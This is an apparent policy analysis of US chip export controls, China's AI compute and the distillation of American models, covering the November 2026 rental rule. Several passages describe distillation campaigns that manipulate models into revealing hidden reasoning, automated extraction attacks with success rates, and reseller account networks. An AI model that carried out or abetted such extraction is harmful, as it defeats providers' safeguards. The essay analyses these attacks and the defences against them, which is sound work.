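Heim's comparison with employees works well for jobs that an economy needs done millions of times, but poorly for an attack that has to succeed only once. If a cyberattack took 1,000 copies of a model, each running on eight H100s, the attackers would need 8,000 chips, less than 0.2% of the compute that IFP estimates China has. Having sixteen times as many chips as China would not help the United States prevent that attack.

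A small team of AI agents might be enough to design a dangerous weapon, after which materials, laboratories and skilled people would limit progress more than chips would. This kind of harm therefore depends mainly on when a rival's model becomes good enough to find such a design, and distillation can bring that date forward.

Running more copies of a model helps with cyber defence. An attacker needs only one flaw, but defenders have to search all the software they depend on, repair what they find and check that each repair works. With several times as many copies, they can cover more code before the follower catches up. A compute advantage also helps the leader's offensive hackers, who could use the same copies to search for flaws to attack.

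### Chips that serve other purposes

Moonshot couldn't run enough copies of Kimi K3 to meet demand, which illustrates Heim's argument. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot came close to its server limit after the release and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity.

Serving customers also takes chips away from research. CHIP's *Szanse Chin na wyprzedzenie USA w wyścigu o AI są małe* (2026) reports that American companies can put huge resources into future generations of AI, while Chinese rivals have to use their capacity for current operations. According to the same article, Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, saw less than a 20% chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American giants within three to five years.

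American companies don't use all their chips for frontier work either. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI notes that such companies' internal uses include AI features in Google search. Because some chips are used to rank videos or summarise search results rather than for work like drug design, a national total overstates how many advanced AI workers the United States is running today. Companies could still move those chips to other work, and the revenue from their current uses may help pay for more.

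Few American chips seem to be idle for lack of customers. Amazon doesn't expect to meet demand for computing power this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours. A shortage of electricity is a more likely cause. Chan warns of a growing energy bottleneck for American data centres, while China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Qian replies that spare electricity can't make up for missing chips and memory. She is right about China's immediate problem, but American companies could still lose part of their advantage if they bought chips faster than they could power them.

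### Faster adoption of weaker models

A country can get more out of a weaker model if more of its businesses use it. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about building human-level AI than about putting AI into factories, hospitals and government services. China has deep supply chains for electronics and robots, and the manufacturer Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that people who fixate on what drives American leadership today overlook how China will use its own strengths as the technology changes.

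It is less clear whether China is adopting AI faster. CHIP lists slow uptake among businesses as one of China's weaknesses. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. Chan's strongest evidence is that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. But downloads don't show how much people use a model, or in which country.

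Open-weight models also complicate Heim's link between chips and reach, because Chinese models can spread abroad on other people's hardware without using China's scarce chips. The American company Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. China may gain influence from this, but Airbnb gets the cheaper customer service. To raise productivity at home, Chinese businesses still need chips in China or rented ones abroad, and rapid adoption will exhaust that capacity sooner. Adoption can therefore make up for a shortage of compute only while there is spare capacity.

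### What a compute lead is good for

A compute lead is most useful for economic growth and large defensive projects, since both need many copies of a model running at once. It also gives a coalition something to bargain with. IFP expects about 65% of China's compute in 2027 to come from American-designed chips, which the United States could offer or withhold, and American companies can sell AI services abroad on a scale that Chinese companies can't yet match. A strategy of dominance would need much more, because a large economy with good models could still threaten its rivals with far fewer copies.

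A compute lead helps alignment work indirectly. A company that stops training more capable models for a year can keep selling its existing ones and use spare chips for safety experiments. It can also resume training faster than a rival with fewer chips. These advantages can make a pause easier to sustain, but they don't prevent a rival that keeps training from reaching a dangerous capability in the meantime.

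A compute lead should last longer than a lead in models. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Epoch thinks Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028.

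## How defenders of export controls answer the distillation objection

America's lead in compute depends partly on export controls, and distillation gives critics of those controls a strong argument:

1. The controls exist to preserve America's lead in AI capability.
2. Capability can cross the border as text, which chip controls don't stop.
3. The controls therefore preserve little of the lead.
4. They still cost American chipmakers sales, and they may push China to build its own chips.

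The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the rules to weaker chips and more kinds of equipment. It also began requiring licences for 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS said the aim was to keep China from buying advanced computing chips and from making chips "critical for military advantage", which is narrower than preserving a general lead in AI. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory. By then its aims included delaying China's advanced AI and impairing the country's chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

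Since then, policy has gone back and forth. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, made it easier to get a licence for the H200 in January 2026, and restricted renting chips abroad in November 2026.

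### Who makes the objection

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that the gap narrowed over three years of tightening controls, which failed to open a lasting one. They think the controls may have sped up the narrowing by forcing China to develop cheaper, open and self-sufficient technology, which it then gave away. Graylin has posts at Stanford and the Asia Society. Rosenwasser, a former finance chief of the US intelligence community, runs the firm Four Corners Analysis.

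Jensen Huang had a much more direct stake when he called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, because he was chief executive of Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) reports his complaint that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that China had developed competing technology anyway. Nvidia had just written off $4.5 billion of H20 chips, which it had designed for China and couldn't sell to anyone else, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025).

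*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University in China, predicts that American pressure will make developers innovate faster and rely more on their own chips, data and models. Fudan's commentary closely follows Beijing's line. The paper also argues that Americans exaggerate what distillation can do, because a model's architecture and the engineering that makes it cheap to run don't transfer through its outputs.

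None of these critics makes the whole argument. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't discuss distillation, Huang was complaining about lost sales and new competitors, and Fudan's commentary casts doubt on the second step. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) makes the clearest claim that outputs undermine chip controls, describing distillation as undercutting them "at the software layer", but it calls for tougher measures.

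The critics' arguments are hard to combine into one case. If Chinese companies have learned little from the outputs of American models, leakage can't be what defeats the controls, but if they have learned a great deal, China is less self-sufficient than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest.

### Anthropic's defence, before and after the distillation campaigns

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, and many people took its reported training cost of about $6 million as proof that chip controls had failed. Amodei replied that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling for years, and that developers spend the savings on smarter models instead of buying fewer chips. He therefore found a cheap Chinese model unsurprising and expected the number of chips to still determine who led. He took no position on whether DeepSeek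 had distilled Western models.

Amodei's essay, which Toner quotes, also forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". On that schedule, controls would have been worth having even if they held China back for only two or three years.

By May 2026, distillation had become central to Anthropic's case for export controls. Anthropic's *2028* attributes China's small lag to talented researchers, loopholes in the chip controls, and large-scale distillation. It calls the controls "incredibly successful" but also says they have not gone far enough. Both claims can be true, but together they are hard to test, because Anthropic can credit the controls if the lag is large and blame the loopholes if it is small. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

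### Comparing the lead with a world without controls

Defenders of export controls argue that a lead of six or seven months, which looks small after four years of restrictions, should be compared with the lead America would have if China could buy any chip it wanted. Anthropic believes that China would then have had everything it needed to match or overtake the United States. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge". The executive may overstate the need for chips because he wants to buy them, but his view is still more informative than a claim by an American supporter of the controls.

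IFP estimates that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, which helps show what those who raise the distillation objection would need to prove. Suppose, for illustration, that American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones with the controls and would have four times as much without them.

| Effect of distillation | Lead without controls | Lead with controls | Months the controls preserve |
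|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Equal to four times as much compute | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Recovers half of any lead | 3.3 | 6.5 | 3.3 |

Leakage shrinks the lead in both cases, but the controls still preserve at least half as many months of lead as they would without leakage. They would become nearly worthless only if model outputs could make up for almost any shortage of chips, and the distillation experiments give no reason to expect that.

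This answers the argument that the controls preserve little because capability leaks. However, the table assumes that the controls cut Chinese compute by a factor of four, and nobody knows the real factor. Chinese laboratories are also short of money, as even Anthropic acknowledges. If the controls only halved Chinese compute, they preserve about 1.6 to 3.3 months of lead.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's claim that the gap has narrowed since 2023 doesn't settle whether export controls work either. Even if the claim is true, the gap would have narrowed further if Chinese companies had been able to buy more chips and those chips had helped them.

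### Distillers need chips too

Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to weaken distillation as well, because effective distillation requires some minimum amount of compute, though it doesn't estimate how much. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from IAPS, a think tank that wants stronger government action, similarly argues that advanced chips let a distiller operate on a larger scale and turn what it collects into a competing product. Its example is V4, which DeepSeek reportedly trained in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and which IAPS thinks also relied on distillation.

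DeepSeek's experiments with R1 support part of this argument, because larger student models learned much more from the same examples. A company that wants a frontier-sized model therefore can't use the outputs of American models as a substitute for chips.

Distillation saves compute, so chip controls give laboratories a stronger reason to distil, which complicates the defenders' case. AI Under Heaven cites a former ByteDance researcher who says that shortages of chips and good data led some Chinese laboratories to distil from Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. The need for chips limits what a distiller can achieve at the frontier, but it does little to stop someone from training a small, specialised model.

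### Controls also limit how many copies China can run

Defenders can also use Heim's argument about deployment, which holds for work that needs many copies of a model running inside China.

Chinese laboratories' shortage of chips matters less abroad, because foreign customers can run Chinese open-weight models on their own chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that these models handled less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, in late 2024, and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Singapore based its national model on Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic replies that businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed American ones. It adds that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed, which would require them to serve foreign customers themselves and make their shortage of chips matter more.

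Military use is harder for defenders to address. According to Just Security, researchers have found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and a chip shortage wouldn't prevent uses that need only a few copies of a model. The deployment argument is therefore stronger for economic competition than for the military purpose BIS gave for the controls in 2023.

### Controls with large holes

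Defenders also say that the United States has never fully tried chip controls. Chinese companies have had several ways to get American computing power:

- Smuggling. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.
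- Renting. A Chinese company could use chips in another country without importing them. Some companies carried their training data to Southeast Asia to use clusters there.
- Permitted sales. Chinese companies could buy weaker chips such as the H20 for a time, and since January 2026 BIS has considered H200 licences for commercial buyers case by case.
- New subsidiaries. The research firm Kharon found that Chinese technology companies had created unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of the United States restricting the parent company.
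- Foreign factories. Chinese companies could design chips and have them made abroad.

Renting reached an especially large scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the AI Diffusion Rule came out, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years. Meta had about that much worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of the Malaysian capacity belonged to American companies, but Patel thought much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

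These routes weaken the claim that strict controls have failed, because China never faced strict controls, but they don't show that strict controls would work. Just Security acknowledges that each restriction so far has produced a workaround, which then needed another restriction. If defenders can always point to one more loophole, no result will count against the policy. The fairest comparison is between no controls and the controls officials can enforce, including whatever smuggling remains.

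The export controls seem to have limited the supply of compute, since Chinese laboratories still have far less of it than American ones despite every route they used to get it. It is still unclear how much of that gap comes from the controls and how much from a shortage of money.

### The November 2026 rule

A BIS rule aimed mainly at renting took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

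The rule sets its threshold in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's rated power:

- TPP of one chip = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second × bit length of the numbers

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 Nvidia H100s or 223 B300s would cross the threshold. Data centres that share work count as one, even if only a digital link connects them.

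Chinese companies would struggle to avoid the rule by spreading chips across many data centres. IFP estimates that they rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s. To stay below the threshold everywhere, they would have to divide these among about 1,300 data centres that didn't share any work.

A company could still do substantial training in one data centre below the threshold. DeepSeek used 101,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero from an existing base model. If 757 H100s worked as fast as DeepSeek's chips, they could repeat that training in less than six days. The rule is therefore much better suited to stopping large pretraining runs and mass deployment than to stopping the training of an existing model on distilled data.

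Chip sellers must now find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about any forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers data centres that train models for supply to restricted companies, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by paying someone else to do the training.

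To curb smuggling, BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also gave foreign factories fewer ways to treat Chinese-designed chips as uncontrolled.

The rule still has several gaps. It doesn't cover chips in data centres inside the United States. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many it approves.

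The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026). It had also supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals, but companies had built data centres on the understanding that they were allowed.

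The rule makes it easier to test whether China's models have depended on access to foreign chips. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### Whether copying keeps a follower behind

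Some people worry less about leakage because a company that copies the leader always has to wait for the leader. AI Under Heaven compares Chinese AI with the Soviet chip industry, whose engineers were ordered to copy an American chip exactly. The historian Chris Miller argues that this policy condemned the Soviet Union to permanent second place. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, similarly warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original.

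The comparison with Soviet chips is loose. Soviet engineers were copying the product, whereas Chinese laboratories use American outputs as one ingredient in models they design and train themselves, so they can copy the skills they lack and do original work on the rest. They have also made real advances. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

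A close follower could also overtake if the leader slowed down or if the follower made an important discovery first. AI Under Heaven warns more specifically that if Chinese laboratories managed to distil a system that could improve itself, they would no longer need American models to copy.

Even if copying keeps China in second place, this isn't much of a defence of chip controls, because distillation alone would only reproduce what American companies had already done even if there were no controls. The controls may still strengthen the effect. If a chip shortage makes Chinese laboratories imitate more and experiment less, it could keep them close to the frontier but make them less likely to pass it. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect nearly the opposite, that shortages will encourage invention. There are Chinese examples of both, and they don't show which effect is larger.

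### Adding a second control

The simplest reply is that if capability escapes through outputs, the United States should restrict outputs as well as chips. Anthropic wants action on both. IAPS would link the two by having BIS consider whether a customer might use the chips for distillation when it decides whether to allow a chip sale or rental. Just Security favours putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. These companies would then lose access to the easier H200 licensing, so the chip controls would also serve as a penalty for distillation.

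This reply is logically sound, because a second way of losing the lead is no reason to stop guarding against the first. Its practical value depends on whether anyone can restrict outputs without unacceptable drawbacks. Fedasiuk thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Toner worries that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good if they made American products less competitive or diverted resources from more serious threats.

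An episode in June 2026 gives some idea of how disruptive a complete block would be. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that customers could use across borders. Commerce later reversed its decision, but foreign customers had learned that they could lose access to American models overnight. The order wasn't about distillation, and a narrower measure would be less disruptive, though it would also prevent less distillation.

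### Whether the controls push China to make its own chips

Export controls could shorten the American lead by speeding up China's chip industry, even if nothing leaked through model outputs. Anthropic answers that the Chinese government was already investing heavily in chipmaking before the controls, through the Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund, and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind.

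Those chipmakers needed customers as well as money, though, and there were few to win when Nvidia had 95% of the market. The controls forced Chinese AI companies to look elsewhere, which gave Huawei and its rivals buyers they might not have attracted otherwise. Huang's complaint is reasonable on this point, even though he has an interest in making it.

But selling more American chips might not have prevented this. After Washington approved limited H200 sales, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the chip, even though it is better than the Chinese chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that Beijing wanted to steer demand towards Chinese chips. They take this as a sign that China isn't putting a race to human-level AI ahead of all its other goals. It is also a sign that Beijing will pursue its own chips whether or not the United States offers to sell.

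Beijing seems much less worried about relying on American AI outputs than on American chips. AI Under Heaven reports that in August the Communist Party's main theoretical magazine defended distillation as legitimate. The reason may be that a company can keep the answers it has collected but always needs new chips.

Chinese chipmakers have extra demand, but the controls on chipmaking tools and memory make it harder for them to produce enough good chips to meet it. So far the limit on supply appears to have the stronger effect, because Huawei still produces only a few percent as much processing power as Nvidia. This could change if Chinese companies learn to make better tools and memory. The objection about Chinese chips is therefore more serious for the 2030s than for the next two or three years, when Amodei forecasts the critical period will fall.

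### What could count against the controls

The strongest reply is the comparison with a world without controls. Even if the lead is small and leakage is heavy, controls could still be preserving several months of that lead. Whether they are depends on how much compute Chinese companies would otherwise have had. The need for chips adds some support at the frontier. The arguments about deployment and a second control are sound within limits. The claim that copying keeps China behind has little to do with whether the United States should restrict chips.

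Defenders would have a stronger case if they specified what evidence would change their minds. Some possible results would be hard to explain away:

- A Chinese company comes close to the American frontier with a large model that it trained on Chinese chips and without American outputs. This would suggest that neither control protects much of the lead.
- China loses most of its smuggled and rented compute, but the gap in capability doesn't widen over the next 18 months or so. This would suggest that foreign chips matter less than defenders think.
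- Huawei's output grows much faster than Nvidia's instead of falling further behind, as forecasters expect. This would suggest that restrictions on tools and memory are failing to offset the extra demand for Chinese chips.

A wider gap between American and Chinese models in 2027 wouldn't prove that the chip controls had worked, because American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time as BIS restricted chip rentals. ByteDance could help separate the two effects, because it avoids distilling outside models but reportedly trains its flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. If ByteDance slows down as much as the companies that did distil, the loss of access to chips is the more likely cause. If it keeps its pace while the others slow down, the loss of access to model outputs probably matters more.

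## Whether a lead of months can be defended

Comparing ByteDance with its rivals will be informative only if American providers have cut off most of what those rivals were collecting. Anthropic and OpenAI say their new defences work very well. Even if they do, the lead may not last much longer, because distillers can work with less data than they used to collect and a lead can shrink for reasons unrelated to outputs.

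### The defences of autumn 2026

Both companies concentrated on reasoning traces, which they had mostly hidden from customers but distillers had found ways to recover. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes one such operation. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model repeated its hidden reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

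The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI traced related activity to a cluster of over 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI attributes the core of the cluster to people associated with Moonshot, but can't tell whether everyone involved worked for the same organisation.

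Four requests per user in two days would not look suspicious, so a provider that examined accounts one at a time could easily miss such a campaign. Both companies now look for patterns across many accounts.

Anthropic announced its own measures on 12 October. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, only the organisation that sent a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting reasoning trace, and older Claude models with weaker protections can no longer read traces from newer ones. Anthropic also screens requests with a two-stage classifier, software trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that persistent abusers face bans and usage caps.

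Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports. When refusals are free, a distiller can try as often as it likes and pay only for the attempts that work. If a blocked request costs as much as an answered one, then:

- cost of one usable answer = price of an attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

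A usable answer costs twice as much as an attempt when one in two attempts succeeds, and 500 times as much when one in 500 does.

OpenAI has tightened its sign-up controls and takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman want providers to verify their customers' identities, especially those of bulk buyers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. This would make it harder to open thousands of accounts under false names.

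### What the reported results measure

Anthropic says its defences have made the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract "10 to 100 times lower" than before, a cut of 90–99% (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). This is weak evidence of how many final answers or programs distillers still collect. Anthropic took the measurements itself, on its own platform, and no independent auditor has confirmed them. It presumably counts only the extraction it can recognise, so the true fall is smaller if distillers have found a method it hasn't noticed.

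OpenAI has reported test results, not a fall in real harvesting. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses and tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OpenAI used six models as attackers, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). In another test, the attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind the current request, and their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

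Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two measurements, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model. An automated attacker may also miss tricks that a determined team of people would find. Still, a fall from more than half to one in 500 is too large to dismiss, and OpenAI says it is adding some of the improvements to the older model.

OpenAI also tested how much a distiller loses when it can't see the reasoning. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw only the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer sees. After the initial training, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, according to OKdiario, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most compute that OpenAI tested,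 and the other copy did better with less compute.

OpenAI still concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. But the experiment also suggests that a follower with a good training process of its own may not need much of the reasoning OpenAI hides.

### How much data a 99% cut leaves

Hindustan Times puts Anthropic's September counts at more than 180 million exchanges in five months, or 36 million a month. If Anthropic's percentages applied to exchanges, the remainder would compare with DeepSeek's 800,000 worked examples from R1 as follows:

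| Reduction | Exchanges left per month | Time to collect 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 million | Less than a day |
| 90% | 3.6 million | About a week |
| 99% | 360,000 | A little over two months |

So even after a 99% cut, distillers could collect as many exchanges between one major release and the next as DeepSeek had examples. This comparison probably understates how strong the defences are. Anthropic's percentages refer to reasoning tokens, and most of DeepSeek's examples contained a full reasoning trace, which an ordinary exchange with Claude does not. DeepSeek also counted its examples only after discarding wrong and unreadable attempts, whereas many of the exchanges with Claude never became training examples. Finally, DeepSeek was teaching small models in early 2025, and Hindustan Times notes that matching a frontier model takes far more data.

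However, 360,000 exchanges of the length implied by Nathan Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns would contain roughly three to nine billion tokens, compared with 4.3 billion in all of DeepSeek's examples. Many of those tokens would be repeats, but a distiller that knows it can collect only a little will choose its questions more carefully. The 2023 imitation study showed that a few thousand well-chosen examples can substantially improve a model on one narrow skill.

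Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the benefits of distillation are very uneven. A lab gains most from quickly distilling a skill it has no pipeline to train. A provider that blocks 99% of the data therefore blocks much less than 99% of the benefit if the remaining 1% covers those skills.

### Why some leakage continues

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so distillers go through commercial services that resell access. Wildeford and Bearman describe one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. These services profit from each use and replace the accounts that providers ban. Anthropic now bans some accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, which reduces what each account can collect, but the resellers still have the same financial incentive to continue.

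Customers also need to see a model's actions. In the website experiment described earlier, a student model trained on actions alone lost only about a fifth of its success rate. The autumn defences mostly protect the reasoning, so agentic trajectories are likely to leak more than other kinds of data.

Distillers can also change providers. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation, reports that Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta when answers from OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to get. Much of distillers' work is refining existing data, and Lambert notes that many APIs can do this, though one tends to be best. Moonshot has presumably lost some quality, but Anthropic's 90–99% figure doesn't show how much data Moonshot now gets elsewhere.

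Many companies can then benefit from a single successful campaign, because open-weight models spread the gains. If the strongest Chinese laboratories collect less from Western models, everyone who learns from those laboratories also gets less.

Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long its defences will hold, and OpenAI expects distillers to become more sophisticated. Outside security researchers had already found weaknesses in how OpenAI protected its hidden reasoning, and OpenAI confirmed them. Providers will probably have to keep repairing such weaknesses with each new model.

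### Memoranda, bills and sanctions

The US government took up the problem well before the autumn. Sokhansanj recounts that in April 2026 a White House memorandum warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to deter them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when covert distillation amounts to intellectual property theft. In the autumn, Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata* reported that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had accused six Chinese companies of distilling illicitly for almost two years.

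These statements hadn't made distillation illegal. In mid-November The Straits Times still described it as lawful, and the Commerce Department answered Reuters' questions by citing earlier statements such as Bessent's.

Wildeford and Bearman argue that Chinese companies went ahead because they faced almost no consequences for getting caught. They want the US government to use two existing powers. It could put the companies on the Entity List, after which BIS would by default refuse licences to export controlled American goods to them. It could also impose financial sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers people and companies that support trade secret theft as well as those that commit it, and so could include resellers.

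Both powers have limits. Chinese companies already need licences for the best chips, so an Entity List designation would take less from them than from most foreign companies. Financial sanctions would hurt a company like Alibaba, which does a lot of business abroad, more than a start-up that mostly sells in China. To use the act against distillers, the government would also have to treat a model's capabilities, extracted through millions of answers, as a trade secret, which Wildeford and Bearman concede would be a novel interpretation. A court might doubt that an answer the provider sold to a customer can be secret.

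The main objection to broader rules is that they would restrict legitimate research. Wildeford and Bearman write that the difference between a distillation attack and ordinary distillation is intent. A rule based on technique would therefore cover both. A law against training on a model's answers without permission could have stopped the 2023 study that exposed the weaknesses of imitation models. It would also affect small companies that use a larger model's answers to train a cheap one for a single task, depending on how it defined a competing product.

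Rules against fraudulent accounts and unauthorised reselling would avoid most of this damage, since an academic who opens an account in her own name would not break them. They would not cover a company that distils through accounts it obtained honestly, but the campaigns Anthropic describes relied on fraud.

The line is also unclear in China. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. A clear answer might change their behaviour more than American sanctions do, but Beijing encourages distillation for its factories, so it has little reason to give a strict one.

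### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The best evidence that the defences are affecting the lead is a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times. Two people familiar with the matter said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. That person also said Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that new American limits on renting chips could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

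The link between safeguards and the delay therefore depends on one anonymous source, who called the safeguards only part of the cause. Z.ai didn't immediately respond. Someone close to a Chinese company might prefer to blame Washington and Anthropic for a delay that had more ordinary causes. But Chinese laboratories usually play down their dependence on American outputs, so an insider who admits to it is contradicting their public position.

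On November 23, Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. By Z.ai's own account, a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is true, the missing flagship matters less than its size suggests.

This order of events doesn't quite match what Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Chan expects the defences against distillation to first affect post-training, the later stage that improves a model's performance on particular tasks, and so the smaller releases between flagships. He expects the limits on compute to hurt the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. Yet the smaller release came out and the flagship is late. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.4 on data it had already collected, or the chip shortage may explain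 more of the flagship's delay than the source suggested.

Moonshot's problem is mainly compute. GSMinfo reports that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027 if Moonshot lost all its overseas capacity and its release interval doubled, as its unnamed insiders expect. Moonshot has given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. It is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. If it finds replacements, the delay will be shorter.

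A longer wait increases the average American lead even if each new model is as good as expected, because the gap keeps growing between releases:

- average gap = gap on release day + half the time between releases

Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out. Moonshot's average gap would be 7.4 months if it released a model every six months and 10.4 months if it released one every 12. The slower schedule would therefore give the United States three more months on average, provided that no other Chinese company released a better model in between and that Kimi K4 was no further behind at release than Kimi K3 was.

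Other Chinese companies might well fill the gap. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at a competitive level.

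ByteDance provides some evidence about outputs that doesn't depend on anonymous sources at its rivals. Zhang Yiming acknowledged to his staff in July that his ban on distillation was making the company fall behind, according to Hindustan Times. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm done by his own policy.

### What would still erode the lead

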